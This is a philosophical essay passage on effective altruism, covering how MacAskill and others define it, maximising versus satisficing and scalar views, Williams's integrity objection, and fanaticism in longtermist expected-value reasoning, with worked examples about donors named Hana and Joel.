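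Manheim describes utilitarianism as "totalizing, optimizing, impartial beneficentrism". Each adjective can be dropped. Effective altruists keep "impartial" but drop "totalizing", because they allow people to have other priorities. Manheim thinks most criticism of utilitarianism is aimed at its totalising character. His definition also needs a rule for adding up welfare, because all three adjectives could apply to someone who isn't a utilitarian. She could put impartial welfare ahead of everything else and always choose the best outcome, but count a gain for a badly off person as more valuable than an equal gain for a rich one.

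Manheim also distinguishes two ways of understanding priority. On the first, a person sets aside a share of her resources to help others. He favours 10% of income, but someone who gives 1% or 50% also treats helping others as a priority. On the second, a person must do some share of the good she could do.

The second has very different results, though it sounds like a small change. Suppose Hana could take a job in which she would save 10,000 lives over her career. To achieve a tenth of the good open to her, she must save 1,000. According to *What is social impact?*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, most graduates who give 10% of their income to highly effective charities can save more than 40 lives over a lifetime. At that rate, Hana would save about 400 if she stayed in an ordinary job and gave away everything she earned. She would have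 nothing to live on and would still have done less than half of what the standard requires, so she could meet it only by changing careers.

The standard also rises when better opportunities appear. If someone offered Hana a job that would save 100,000 lives, she would have to save at least 10,000, and her previous best option would now be barely good enough. When the best options are hundreds of times better than ordinary ones, requiring a tenth of the best excludes nearly everything except the options near the top. She may still choose among those, so the standard isn't quite maximising. But as Manheim says, it comes close to making beneficence decide most of a person's choices, and he doesn't think the movement's organisations or leaders understand priority this way.

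Requiring a share of someone's resources avoids the problem but admits people who do very little good. It also leaves open whose good counts. Manheim thinks the word "impartial" hides almost all of the philosophical disagreement within effective altruism. Its members agree that nationality and social class don't matter, but they agree much less about people who don't exist yet, and few would count a chicken's happiness as equal to a human's.

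### MacAskill's definition

The founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name "effective altruism" by a vote among seventeen people in December 2011, but they adopted no definition, and for some years people supplied their own. Peter Singer's included a duty to do the most good we can. Others defined effective altruism as a question to investigate or as a community of people investigating it.

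MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, explains the wording he later led the Centre in drawing up and gives a more exact version. He compares the task to engineering, because he is trying to design a useful concept rather than discover a truth about morality. He wants the concept to match what effective altruists do and what the movement's leaders take it to mean. He also wants it to have as much public value as possible, so it must be broad enough for people with many moral views and definite enough to help them do more good than they otherwise would.

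He defines effective altruism as an intellectual project and a practical one. The intellectual project is to use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, where "good" tentatively means well-being, counted impartially. The practical project is to use the answers to try to improve the world.

The first clause is about evidence and reasoning. MacAskill means much more by this than randomised trials, though critics often take it to mean only those. In such trials, researchers give a treatment to some people or places and not to others, and compare the results. No trial could reveal the chance that humanity will die out in the next two centuries, so anyone estimating it has to rely on theory, history and argument.

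People can do more good by giving more or by using what they give better. MacAskill's definition covers only the second, so maximising means doing the most good with a given amount of resources. If Joel puts aside £20 and finds the best use for it, he has maximised in this sense, whatever he does with the rest of his money.

The clause about well-being has an exact meaning. Two worlds that contain the same people, finite in number, are equally good if each person in the first can be paired with a different person in the second who is equally well off. Suppose Maya's well-being is 80 and Tom's is 20. Swapping the two numbers makes the world neither better nor worse, because only well-being counts and it doesn't matter who has which level. But the condition doesn't settle whether it would be better for Maya and Tom to have 50 each, so people who care about equality or give priority to the worst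 off can accept it, as can utilitarians. It also doesn't compare worlds with different people, so disputes about population size stay open.

MacAskill means the clause to leave room for different views about the well-being of different creatures too, but his wording doesn't quite allow for them. Suppose a woman's well-being is 50 and a hen's is 10. If they swapped levels, the new world would be equally good under the condition, but Joel would say it was much worse. He can accept the condition if he thinks a hen could never have a well-being of 50, but not if he thinks the same amount of well-being matters less in a hen.

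MacAskill rejected a definition that allowed any view of the good, because white supremacists could then count as effective altruists. He also rejected allowing only one view, such as the view that total happiness is all that matters, because that would exclude many people already in the movement. He decided against the phrase "reasonable views" because somebody would have to say which views are reasonable. His definition provisionally excludes people who value art or biodiversity for its own sake. If the movement came to believe that the best way to do good might well involve such goods, he would replace "benefiting others" with "doing good".

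MacAskill's definition of effective altruism includes no obligation. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% opposed including any requirement to make sacrifices and 12.5% favoured one. He also left out a conditional duty, under which anyone who gives at all must give where it does the most good. He mentions a person who has already given away most of her money and wants to spend a little on a less effective charity that is dear to her. Any rule about cases like hers would be controversial. He thinks the obvious compromise, that everyone has some reason to do as much good as possible, is too weak to be interesting.

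Ordinary members were more willing to talk about duty. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 people in the movement, 56.5% said they thought of effective altruism more as a duty or obligation, and 37.7% as an opportunity. The sample was self-selected, but the results suggest that the definition was deliberately weaker than what many members believed.

Defining effective altruism as a project makes it easy for people to join without agreeing on what is good. Joel has to think that well-being is one good, not that it is the only one, and be willing to find out how some of his money can promote it most. He can pursue his interest in paintings separately. By 2023 the movement's website, as quoted by Chappell, defined effective altruism even more simply as "the project of trying to find the best ways of helping others", and acting on them. The word "best" still implies maximising, but the definition leaves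 out impartiality and the nature of well-being.

### Social impact and respect for other values

80,000 Hours defines social impact, again tentatively, as promoting total expected well-being, considered impartially and over the long term. Three of these terms commit it to more than MacAskill's definition does. "Total" implies that adding happy people makes the world better. "Expected" means weighing each result by its probability. "Long term" includes everyone who might ever live. The organisation says that it is uncertain about "total" and gives some weight to other views.

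It then limits what people should do to pursue this well-being. They should avoid anything that seems very wrong by ordinary standards, develop a good character, look after their families and personal projects, and respect other people's important values and be willing to compromise with them. So the organisation ranks more outcomes than MacAskill's definition does, but sets more explicit limits on acting on that ranking. It makes no strong claim about duty and, if pressed, would say only that people should help others when they can benefit them a lot while giving up little themselves.

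The organisation gives several reasons for the limits. People in the past held moral views that now seem abhorrent, so present views probably contain mistakes too. Projects that pursued an abstract ideal to the exclusion of everything else have often ended badly. 80,000 Hours also expects people who respect these limits to have more impact in the long run. That last reason wouldn't reassure a wary partner. If Hana respected Joel's values only because it helped her do more good, he might wonder what she would do once it stopped helping. But the organisation also gives weight to the view that respect matters in itself, and on that view Hana would still have a reason to respect his values.

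### How broad effective altruism can be

Gabriel (2017), in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, distinguishes a thin version of effective altruism from a thick one. On the thin version, people should use a substantial amount of their spare resources to do the most good they can, and may hold almost any theory of what is good. The thick version adds that consequences determine what is right, that welfare is what makes outcomes good, and that charities should be compared using tools such as randomised trials and cost-effectiveness analysis. Gabriel mostly criticises the thick version, because he thinks it explains many of the movement's judgements. Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, reply that the movement's ethics, causes and methods are much broader than this. MacAskill's definition is in one way weaker than even Gabriel's thin version, because it makes no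 claim about what people should do or how much they should contribute.

Gabriel suggested that the movement could let people choose their own values, within limits, and advise them on how best to promote those values. In *Effective Altruism*, Berg (2018) argues against this with a series of imaginary donors whose gifts all concern reproductive care.

| Donor | Gift | Does the most for the donor's own values? | Does the most good impartially? |
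|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | Care for very poor women in developing countries | Yes | Perhaps: evaluators disagree |
| Beatriz | Reproductive rights in the United States | Yes | No |
| Chuck | His sister's group, which improves care in a wealthy community | Yes | No |
| Dahlia | Groups that block access, because she wants people to suffer | Yes, but the values are malicious | No |
| Evelyn | A group whose flyer arrived on the day she heard some upsetting news | No: she did no research | No |

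If donors may choose their own values, the movement can turn away Dahlia, whose values are malicious, and Evelyn, who pursues hers carelessly. But it has no reason to turn away Chuck, because his values are harmless and his sister's group serves them well. Someone who objects that other women need the money more is judging him by the impartial good, and by that standard Beatriz fails too, and perhaps even Anne.

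Berg concludes that such a movement would only tell people to pursue their own goals efficiently, which is common sense. Members would no longer have grounds to press one another to reconsider their causes. Beatriz might stop giving altogether if Congress guaranteed the care she wants, whereas somebody who cared about the impartial good would move on to the next problem. Berg also considers a movement that welcomes everyone in public while its core members privately hold to the impartial standard. Newcomers would feel used if they found out that core members had hidden this, but being open about it would mean inviting people in while telling them that their giving was second best.

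Her argument against choosing one's own values is strong. She is less convincing against a compromise in which members all aim at the impartial good but may disagree about what it is. She imagines Francis, who thinks people have obligations only to humans and pays for factory-farmed meat to relieve a famine. She says that once the movement accepts Francis, it will struggle to draw a line between his values and others. But a line can be useful even if it isn't obvious, and MacAskill draws one by asking whether it matters who gets which level of well-being. People can disagree about whether this test excludes Francis, but it clearly excludes Chuck's reason for favouring his sister's group.

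In *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, Berkey proposes four commitments as the minimum a person must accept to count as an effective altruist. They are that people's needs and interests give others strong reasons to act, that everyone's interests matter equally wherever they live, that people should base decisions about how to improve the world on evidence, and that well-off people have at least some duty to help, whether or not they want to.

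Berkey lets members disagree about many things. A member may believe in rights that nobody should violate even for the greater good, or give priority to the worst off. She may be a libertarian who opposes taxing people to help the poor, and she may doubt that preventing human extinction matters more than relieving poverty. Berkey allows less disagreement on some other questions. He thinks members can discount an animal's interests only modestly relative to similar human ones, and should give nearly full weight to future people who will exist whatever anyone does now. Joel, who gives animals little weight and thinks future generations can look after themselves, would probably not qualify as a member, though he could still fund bed nets with someone who did.

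Berkey's fourth commitment conflicts with MacAskill's definition. Berkey points out that effective altruists criticise people who spend all their spare money on luxuries or give to the local opera house. He doesn't think they can do so consistently unless those people have a duty to do something else. He considers a weaker principle from the philosopher Theron Pummer, that it is wrong to do much less good than one could with no extra sacrifice. But if a man may keep his money and spend it on improving his golf, he may also give it to a charity he loves instead of a better one, because giving up that charity would be a sacrifice too. Under Pummer's principle, the only donors who then act wrongly are those who give to worse charities without particularly caring about them, such as people who respond to a well-made advertisement.

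How much a person must give is harder to say. In Berkey's view, a multi-millionaire who gives away 0.1% of her income isn't an effective altruist, however well she chooses the charity. He thinks members must live by a serious commitment to everyone's equal importance, which for the well off means some significant sacrifice. He compares the four commitments to John Rawls's overlapping consensus, but wants members to keep arguing about the questions they disagree on.

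Chappell describes a way to criticise a choice without accusing anyone of breaking a duty. Among acts that go beyond what morality requires, some are still better than others. A donor who picks a worse one has made a kind of mistake, though others may have no standing to blame her for it. That would let an effective altruist tell an opera donor that his money could do more good elsewhere. It wouldn't fully satisfy Berkey, who thinks a social movement needs to hold that everyone ought to support its aims, as people in the civil rights movement did. He also suspects that arguments about duty attract some people whom nothing else would. But MacAskill reports that Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income, did better when it described giving as an opportunity. Both rely on anecdote and conjecture for these claims.

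### Weak in defence and strong in practice

A definition that nearly everyone accepts is easy to misuse. A person can argue for a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when somebody objects, and return to the bold claim afterwards. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey. Manheim warns effective altruists against promoting a particular charity, career or worldview in this way and, when questioned, answering that nobody can object to doing good effectively.

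Lim's *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity* discusses Singer's and MacAskill's criticism of gifts to charities that train guide dogs. A dog costs $40,000 to $50,000, while $20 to $100 can protect someone in a poor country from trachoma, an infection that causes blindness. The comparison looks decisive if both charities are trying to reduce blindness, but a donor may pay for guide dogs because he wants his own society to be fair and to include disabled people. If effective altruists are open to different moral views, as they say they are when critics call them utilitarians, they can't assume that he has given his money badly.

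Lim suggests that effective altruists say what they are measuring. They can say that well-being is one thing worth promoting, and that preventing trachoma promotes it more cheaply than providing guide dogs does. The donor can agree and keep paying for guide dogs. Effective altruists could still show him a better guide-dog charity, or argue that preventing trachoma also does more for fairness, but they would have to make that argument rather than assume its conclusion.

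Lim uses a very permissive account of effective altruism, on which members may promote almost any value. On MacAskill's definition, the movement openly adopts impartial well-being as its working measure, so its members can consistently rank trachoma prevention above guide dogs. But Singer goes further when he calls giving out of personal attachment misguided. To defend this, he must hold that impartial well-being ought to guide the donor's choice. Berkey's definition supports that claim, but MacAskill's doesn't. An effective altruist can accept either definition, but can't reassure people by appealing to MacAskill's and then rely on Berkey's to blame them.

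The charge therefore has some force against particular arguments, but it is harder to show that the movement as a whole depends on the trick. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder committed to effective altruist principles, spent 42% of its grants on global health and development, 15% on risks from advanced AI, 10% on farm animals and 4% on criminal justice reform. These choices reflect concern for more than what randomised trials can measure. But all these causes make sense as ways to improve or protect lives, and MacAskill thought it unlikely that the movement would soon support art or biodiversity for its own sake. Manheim notes that an effective altruist could in principle study which music programmes do the most good in sub-Saharan Africa, but that this would go against the community's shared priorities.

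In his 2023 paper, Chappell explicitly sets aside effective altruism "as it actually exists" and asks only whether some version of the project is worth pursuing. That is a legitimate question, and he can answer yes without endorsing everything the movement does. But later in the paper he accuses the critics of causing children's deaths by discouraging donations, and here he relies on what effective altruists actually do, including the $350 million that Open Philanthropy gave through GiveWell in 2022. He replies, fairly, that critics who judge ideas by their political effects must accept the same test for their own words. But if the lives that donations save count in the movement's favour, any harm of the kind Crary describes has to count against it, and he would need to compare the two. The comparison probably favours him for malaria nets, because there is good evidence that their benefits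 are large. He admits that the case for the movement's other causes is more speculative.

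## From "more is better" to "do the most": maximising and its alternatives

MacAskill's definition of effective altruism asks people to find the best use for whatever they have set aside, and leaves the amount to them. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can stop there. If one thousand pounds should go where it saves the most lives, it isn't obvious why the next thousand, sitting in a holiday fund, should answer to a different standard. The argument for going all the way is short:

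1. The better an outcome is, the more reason a person has to bring it about.
2. No other kind of reason competes with this one.
3. People ought to do whatever they have most reason to do.
4. So people ought always to bring about the best outcome they can.

A directional account needs only the first line, which Hana and Joel both accept. The next two are what would rule out the nets for Hana if she thought that campaigning against factory farming did more good. (Where a ranking has gaps, the conclusion asks only for a maximal option.)

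Philippa Foot, who opposed consequentialism, thought its hold on people came from the idea that nobody could be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, traces it to a habit of thought he calls maximising rationality. If someone wants to achieve a goal, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then other things being equal it is rational to take that option. People reason this way about mortgages and routes to work, and an egoist reasons this way about her own advantage, so the argument doesn't depend on a peculiarly consequentialist notion of reason. But because the principle applies only when other things are equal, it supports the first and third lines fairly well but doesn't show whether anything else competes with good outcomes.

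### Reasons that compete with good outcomes

Most people think something does compete, most obviously agent-centred constraints such as the ban on committing one murder to prevent two. Scheffler grants the appeal of such constraints but still finds them paradoxical. He asks how it can be wrong to act so that fewer murders happen if murder is so objectionable.

Foot's answer is close to Crary's view that there is no measure of good outcomes outside morality. For Foot, comparing states of affairs is part of benevolence, and the comparison no longer arises once justice forbids an act.

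Scheffler doubts this for several reasons. Ordinary people seem to understand the claim that violating someone's rights would have better results in a particular case, and they often describe dilemmas that way. If the claim made no sense, it would be hard to explain why it troubles people who reject consequentialism. His best point is that the puzzle remains without any talk of states of affairs, because one can count the murders. A believer in constraints could reply that she cares only about not committing murder herself, not about the total. But then she would struggle to explain why a man who would profit from a murder, and doesn't mind committing one, has any reason not to. The usual explanation is that murder is objectionable from a standpoint wider than his own, and from that standpoint fewer murders seem preferable.

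This shows that constraints lack an agreed explanation, but they may still be correct, and Scheffler allows that maximising may not be the whole of practical reason. Someone who is more confident that the murder is wrong than she is of any theory of rationality can reasonably keep the constraint even though the puzzle remains unsolved.

A person's own interests may also conflict with bringing about good outcomes. Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994, revised from the 1982 edition) proposes an "agent-centred prerogative", which lets each person give her own interests some fixed multiple of the weight she gives to other people's. She may then choose a less good outcome if the shortfall is no greater than that multiple of what she would have to sacrifice for the better one.

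Suppose the multiple is 10, and Hana could move abroad to run a clinic. Moving would lower her well-being by 4 units and make the world 30 units better overall, after subtracting her loss. Her loss is multiplied by 10 and counts as 40, which is more than 30, so she may stay at home. If the clinic would make the world 50 units better, she has to go. She may go in either case, because the prerogative only adds permissions. Scheffler thinks this permission is much easier to justify than a constraint. People come to care about their projects independently of how much those projects matter to the world at large, and a morality can reasonably allow for that.

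He rejects a simpler device, a "protected zone" in which people must do the most good half of the time and may do anything in the other half. It would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and it would let the egoist spend his half torturing people. The device seems similar to Manheim's reading of effective altruism, in which people maximise with a dedicated share of their resources. But effective altruists who give away a tenth of their income still think ordinary morality governs the other nine tenths, so the worry about torture doesn't apply to them. The worry about a divided life is stronger, though a standing order to a charity probably divides most people's lives no more than paying tax does.

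The prerogative has two problems. First, a multiple of more than 100 would let Hana refuse to die for a hundred strangers, which seems right, but it would also let her refuse to lose an hour's sleep to spare a hundred strangers the same loss, which seems mean. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* improves the prerogative by dropping the fixed proportion between costs and reasons. Second, the original formula doesn't distinguish failing to help from doing harm. If Hana may keep £10,000 that would have saved a stranger, it seems she may also kill a stranger to gain £10,000. Shelly Kagan and others pressed an objection of this kind, and Scheffler later revised the prerogative to meet it. The natural fix is to withhold the extra weight when someone does harm, but that brings back the distinction between doing and allowing that he had hoped to avoid.

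### Good enough

Satisficing consequentialists, the best known of whom is Michael Slote, reject the third line of the argument because they require only a good enough outcome. In a standard example, a doctor hears of an epidemic in a remote village. Going there would do more good than staying in his home town, but it would be dangerous. A satisficer can say that the doctor may stay, and that he goes beyond his duty if he travels. If he could save the villagers by posting a box of tablets, the satisficer can set the threshold higher and say that he must post it.

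Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that every version of the view permits people to prevent good things from happening. Suppose that saving ten people is good enough, and that a lifeboat is about to save fifteen. A bystander cuts its fuel line so that the boat can reach only ten. The outcome passes the threshold, so on this view he has done nothing wrong, even though he gains nothing and five people drown.

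One might add a condition that people may fall short of the best only when doing better would require a sacrifice from them. Bradley argues that attempts of this sort fail as well. If somebody offers the bystander £50 to cut the line, leaving the boat alone means sacrificing £50, so the condition doesn't rule out cutting the line.

*Willpower Satisficing* (Chappell 2019) measures the burden by willpower instead of by loss. On this view, there is a limit to how much willpower anyone is required to use, but people must do as much good as they can with the effort they actually make. The bystander acted wrongly because leaving the boat alone would have taken no more effort than cutting the line. Slater remains unconvinced in both *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* and *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*. A limit on willpower does seem to give the wrong result for violent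 people. A man who finds it exceptionally hard to control his temper might reach the limit before he manages to, and few people would conclude that he may then hit someone.

Much of satisficing's appeal comes from cases like the doctor's, in which doing better would require a great sacrifice. But if the sacrifice is what excuses him, then he has a reason from his own life that competes with the good of the villagers, and a prerogative explains the case just as well. Unlike a prerogative, satisficing also permits people to settle for less when they have no reason to, as in the lifeboat case. So the plausible part of the view gives us a reason to doubt that only outcomes matter, but not much reason to doubt that people should do what they have most reason to do.

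### Better and worse without "ought"

The scalar view keeps the ranking of acts and drops the third line's "ought". Norcross (2006) defends it with an example in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*. Suppose people have a duty to give 10% of their income. Smith is hesitating between giving 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. For each of them, the extra 1% is $5,000. A utilitarian with time to persuade only one of them has no reason to prefer Smith, because $5,000 does the same good whoever gives it. Yet if the line between right and wrong mattered, moving Smith across it should be worth something extra.

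Norcross then makes the sums unequal. Smith is deciding whether to give $10,000, which is his duty, or $9,000. Jones has the same duty but is deciding between $9,000 and $7,999. Persuading Jones to give the larger amount would raise an extra $1,001, compared with $1,000 from Smith. Norcross thinks any utilitarian would persuade Jones, even though Jones will do wrong either way and Smith could be persuaded to do right. So for a utilitarian, the line between right and wrong has no importance of its own.

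This argument works well against utilitarians who believe in a threshold. It gives others little reason to change their minds, since someone who thinks doing one's duty matters in itself may well visit Smith. Norcross says he is addressing people already drawn to consequentialism.

Norcross argues that a morality without demands can still guide people, contrary to the usual complaint, because reasons guide people without commanding them. If someone believes that cauliflower is better for them than pizza, that belief influences what they eat, and it influences them more the bigger they think the difference is. He also accepts that a society might be happier if its members kept talking about right and wrong, in which case utilitarians should encourage them to.

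He also has to explain why "right" doesn't simply mean "supported by the strongest moral reasons", since that definition would bring maximising back. He answers that, if it did mean this, people who believe in going beyond the call of duty would be confused about the meaning of a word, and they plainly aren't. That seems correct about "duty" but less convincing about "ought" in the plain sense people use when asking for advice. If a friend tells you that every consideration favours the earlier train, she adds very little by saying that you ought to take it.

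Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, thinks the dispute is largely about different questions. On this view, a person ought to do the best thing, in the sense that she has most reason to do it, but she is obliged only to do something good enough, and others may blame her if she doesn't. Reasons themselves vary by degree.

These views may not make morality easier to live with. Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that satisficing and scalar views are no less demanding than maximising. A scalar utilitarian drops the word "required" but still compares acts, so if the doctor is troubled by the thought that staying at home is much worse than going, she agrees with him. But the scalar view claims less in one respect that matters for cooperation. Norcross denies that a moral theory can settle how much weight people should give to moral reasons compared with prudential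 or aesthetic ones. A scalar utilitarian can therefore rank every act in the world and still take part in Joel's project simply because she likes working with him.

### When nothing is optional

Maximising is harmless in a small enough area, such as always buying the cheapest petrol. It becomes totalising when no choice is exempt and no other aim can outweigh the total, as in consequentialism. Kagan (1982) describes the result: there is no limit to the sacrifices morality can require, and nobody may ever favour her own interests at the expense of the greater good. Even how to spend a Sunday afternoon is optional only when options tie for best.

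Even if a single criterion should settle some choices, a further argument is needed to show that it should settle all of them. Sen and Williams (1982) point out in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that people often ask what would be right, but that this doesn't show that a single criterion must settle every such question. A rational person might have several values with no common measure. Applying a single criterion to a whole society requires an even larger assumption, that some supreme body chooses on everyone's behalf.

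Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of what goes wrong when one criterion settles everything. He presents two cases in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. In the first, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. In the second, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers him, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the rest will go free, but if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty.

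A utilitarian says that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams allows that this may be the right answer for Jim. But he objects that utilitarianism treats the answer as obvious and leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. On the utilitarian view, Jim is as responsible for the deaths he fails to prevent as for a death he causes, even though the deaths he fails to prevent would result from Pedro's decision. Williams calls this negative responsibility.

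A utilitarian might try to soften the result by counting how wretched George would feel in the job. Williams thinks this is a mistake even on utilitarian terms. If taking the job is for the best, feeling guilty about it is irrational, and counting irrational distress causes problems in other cases. For example, a small minority who harm nobody might live among a majority so prejudiced that the mere sight of them is painful. Enough of that pain could justify driving the minority out, unless the utilitarian discounts it as irrational, in which case he has to discount George's distress too.

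Williams concludes that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity. It requires a man to treat a commitment on which he has built his life as one satisfaction among others, and to give it up whenever other people's projects mean that doing so would increase the total. Scheffler thinks this objection needs restating, because nearly every morality requires people to abandon their projects if things get bad enough. Consequentialism is distinctive in allowing people to attend to their projects only in strict proportion to the impersonal value of doing so. Restated this way, the objection applies to every maximising view with unlimited scope, whatever its theory of the good, but not to a view with a prerogative.

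Jim's case also matters for people who work together, because what a maximiser must do depends on what everyone else intends. Someone with bad intentions can therefore change her duties by making the alternative worse.

Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) imagines a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person spends no time learning the oboe or reading Victorian novels, because she could always be feeding the hungry or raising money for them. Wolf finds this life strangely barren and would not want it for herself or for those she loves. She argues that people also judge lives from a non-moral standpoint, and that moral considerations need not always override it. This directly contradicts the claim that nothing competes with good outcomes, though Wolf does not conclude that moral standards should be lower. A maximiser can reply that the oboe might matter little to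 children who would otherwise die. That reply is fair as long as there are children to save, and the disagreement is so uncomfortable because there are.

### Maximising without thinking about it

Peter Railton replied to Williams and others in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) by separating the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. A tennis player who wants to win may play better by thinking less about winning and becoming absorbed in the game. Similarly, a person who assessed each act by its consequences might do less good than one who simply loved his wife and kept his promises. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" has ordinary affections and acts on them directly. He would try to change his way of life only if he came to believe it was morally indefensible.

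In Railton's example, Juan and his wife Linda live in different cities. One week she sounds low, so he makes an extra trip to see her, though the fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that the trip may be wrong by the consequentialist standard. But Juan may still have the best character available to him, because a man able to stay away that weekend might be colder and do less good over a lifetime. The online textbook by Chappell and colleagues describes another defence, on which concrete concerns are part of a wider utilitarian motive. Juan's concern for Linda would then be part of his concern for people's welfare, and he wouldn't need a second set of motives.

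Railton's reply answers the charge that maximisers must be cold or calculating, but it does less to limit the scope of the view. Juan's marriage must still be justified by its results, and if the facts changed enough he would have to become a different kind of man. Scheffler makes a similar point about older utilitarians. Henry Sidgwick thought people should mostly look after themselves because they know their own needs best. Mill thought that only one person in a thousand had the power to be a public benefactor, and that everyone else need consider only the happiness of a few. Both are claims about what works, so the freedom they allow lasts only while they remain true. Mill's claim is less plausible now, because anyone with a bank account and a few thousand dollars to spare can probably save a stranger's life.

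### How arithmetic can crowd out other aims

A view can also become totalising without anyone intending it to, if one term in the sum is far larger than the rest.

Strong longtermism is roughly the view that the most important feature of our choices today is their effect on the far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). The argument starts from premises that many people accept: future people matter as much as present ones, there could be an enormous number of them, and some present actions might affect whether they live at all.

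Suppose Hana has $5,000, enough to save one child with bed nets if the estimate Chappell cites is right. She could instead give it to a project meant to prevent human extinction. She thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the project does anything useful. If it does, her gift lowers the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. If humanity survives, 10,000 trillion people will live in the future.

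| | Bed nets | Extinction project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her gift makes the difference | Close to 1 | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Lives saved or made possible if it does | 1 | 10,000 trillion |
| Expected lives | 1 | 100 |

The project's expected value is a hundred times that of the nets, though her money would almost certainly achieve nothing there. If Hana were more sceptical and made her estimate of the project's effect a thousand times smaller, the nets would be ten times better. But someone who expected humanity to settle other planets could make the population estimate a million times larger and reverse the result again. Hana could not gather evidence that would settle either number.

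The same arithmetic overrides a prerogative. Suppose losing $5,000 would reduce Hana's well-being by the equivalent of a hundredth of a life, and she may give her own interests 200 times their usual weight. Her loss then counts as much as two lives, so she may keep the money even though it could save a child. But she may not keep it from the extinction project, which counts as much as a hundred lives. She could do that only if the multiple exceeded 10,000, and a person who could weigh her own interests that heavily would hardly ever have to help anyone.

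Philosophers call this fanaticism, meaning a readiness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. It comes from multiplying probabilities by values that have no upper limit, so it is a problem for many views besides longtermism. But the case for reducing the risk of extinction doesn't always depend on it. A government programme that cut the risk by one in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives in expectation, even if only the eight billion people now alive counted. The difficulty arises when the probabilities are tiny and only the size of the future makes up for them.

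### Responses to fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the result because the alternatives are also hard to accept. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better than a certainty of saving one. Reducing the probability by another 1% of its current level and multiplying the lives by ten again seems better still. But after two thousand such steps, the chance of saving anybody is about two in a billion. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out the choices. One can accept the final gamble, refuse some step where a slightly lower probability would bring a vastly greater benefit, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Each option is hard to accept, so the implausibility of fanaticism isn't enough to refute expected value.

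One way to refuse a step is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as people often do when they cross the road. But what this principle permits depends on how one divides up the risk. If each puff from a factory chimney has a one in a billion chance of killing someone, the owner could ignore each puff and emit ten billion of them, which would kill about ten people. Another way is to cap total value, so that extra lives add less and less as their number grows. The importance of rescuing people here would then depend on how many happy people already exist elsewhere, perhaps on planets that nobody will ever visit, and that number seems irrelevant to whether people here need rescuing.

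A partial ordering is a less drastic response. Hana has no evidence that her gift would lower the risk by exactly one in a trillion if the project works. Suppose she regards every figure from one in a trillion down to one in 1,000 trillion as reasonable. The project is then worth 100 expected lives at one end of the range and a tenth of a life at the other, so neither gift ranks above the other and she may choose either. This seems to describe her situation accurately. But the same reasoning also applies to the nets, because a child who survives may have descendants for thousands of years, with unpredictable effects. If Hana has to count all those effects, she may be able to rank few of her choices.

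Arithmetic can also determine a choice when the uncertainty is about morality. Suppose Hana gives a 10% probability to the theory that possible future people count in full, and 90% to a theory that counts only people alive now. If she weights the theories by these probabilities, the extinction project is still worth about ten lives and still beats the nets, so she would choose it because of a theory she thinks is probably false.

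In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) study this form of the problem with an imaginary firefighting robot. The robot can go to a room on the right, where one person has collapsed, or to a room on the left, where there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped. The robot gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory, which favours the left room because saving two lives in expectation is better than saving one. It gives the other 1% to a theory on which it has a near-absolute duty to the person it can see.

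| | Utilitarian theory (99%) | Duty theory (1%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

If the robot averages the scores, it goes right, even though it has 99% confidence in a theory that favours going left. Szabo and colleagues prove that averaging is fanatical to the greatest possible degree, meaning that a theory can dominate however little credence it has. They propose discarding extreme scores before averaging, or ranking actions by their median score. With the median, the robot goes left, and they prove that this method is never fanatical. But it avoids fanaticism by leaving out how much is at stake. If Hana were 51% confident in a theory that mildly favoured some act and 49% confident in one on which the act was a catastrophe, she would go ahead if she followed the median. Discarding extreme scores is a compromise,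 and somebody has to decide how many to discard.

Another option is to keep the sum but limit which choices depend on it. Scheffler asks whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much others would gain. A firm limit of that kind, or a requirement to give only a fixed share of her income, would protect Hana where a multiple of her own interests does not. Neither would necessarily help Joel. If Hana gives that share wherever expected value is highest, and her estimates favour the extinction project, none of it will go to nets.

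## Whether a direction is enough without a destination

So far, Hana and Joel have only had to compare the options in front of them. But a change that makes things better this year can put a larger improvement out of reach, so someone who always chose the better option could end up worse off than necessary. Political philosophers have argued about this because many of them try to describe a perfectly just society, and they disagree about whether such a description helps anyone reform the society they live in. Their arguments concern justice, but most apply to any value that comes in degrees.

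### Sen's two claims

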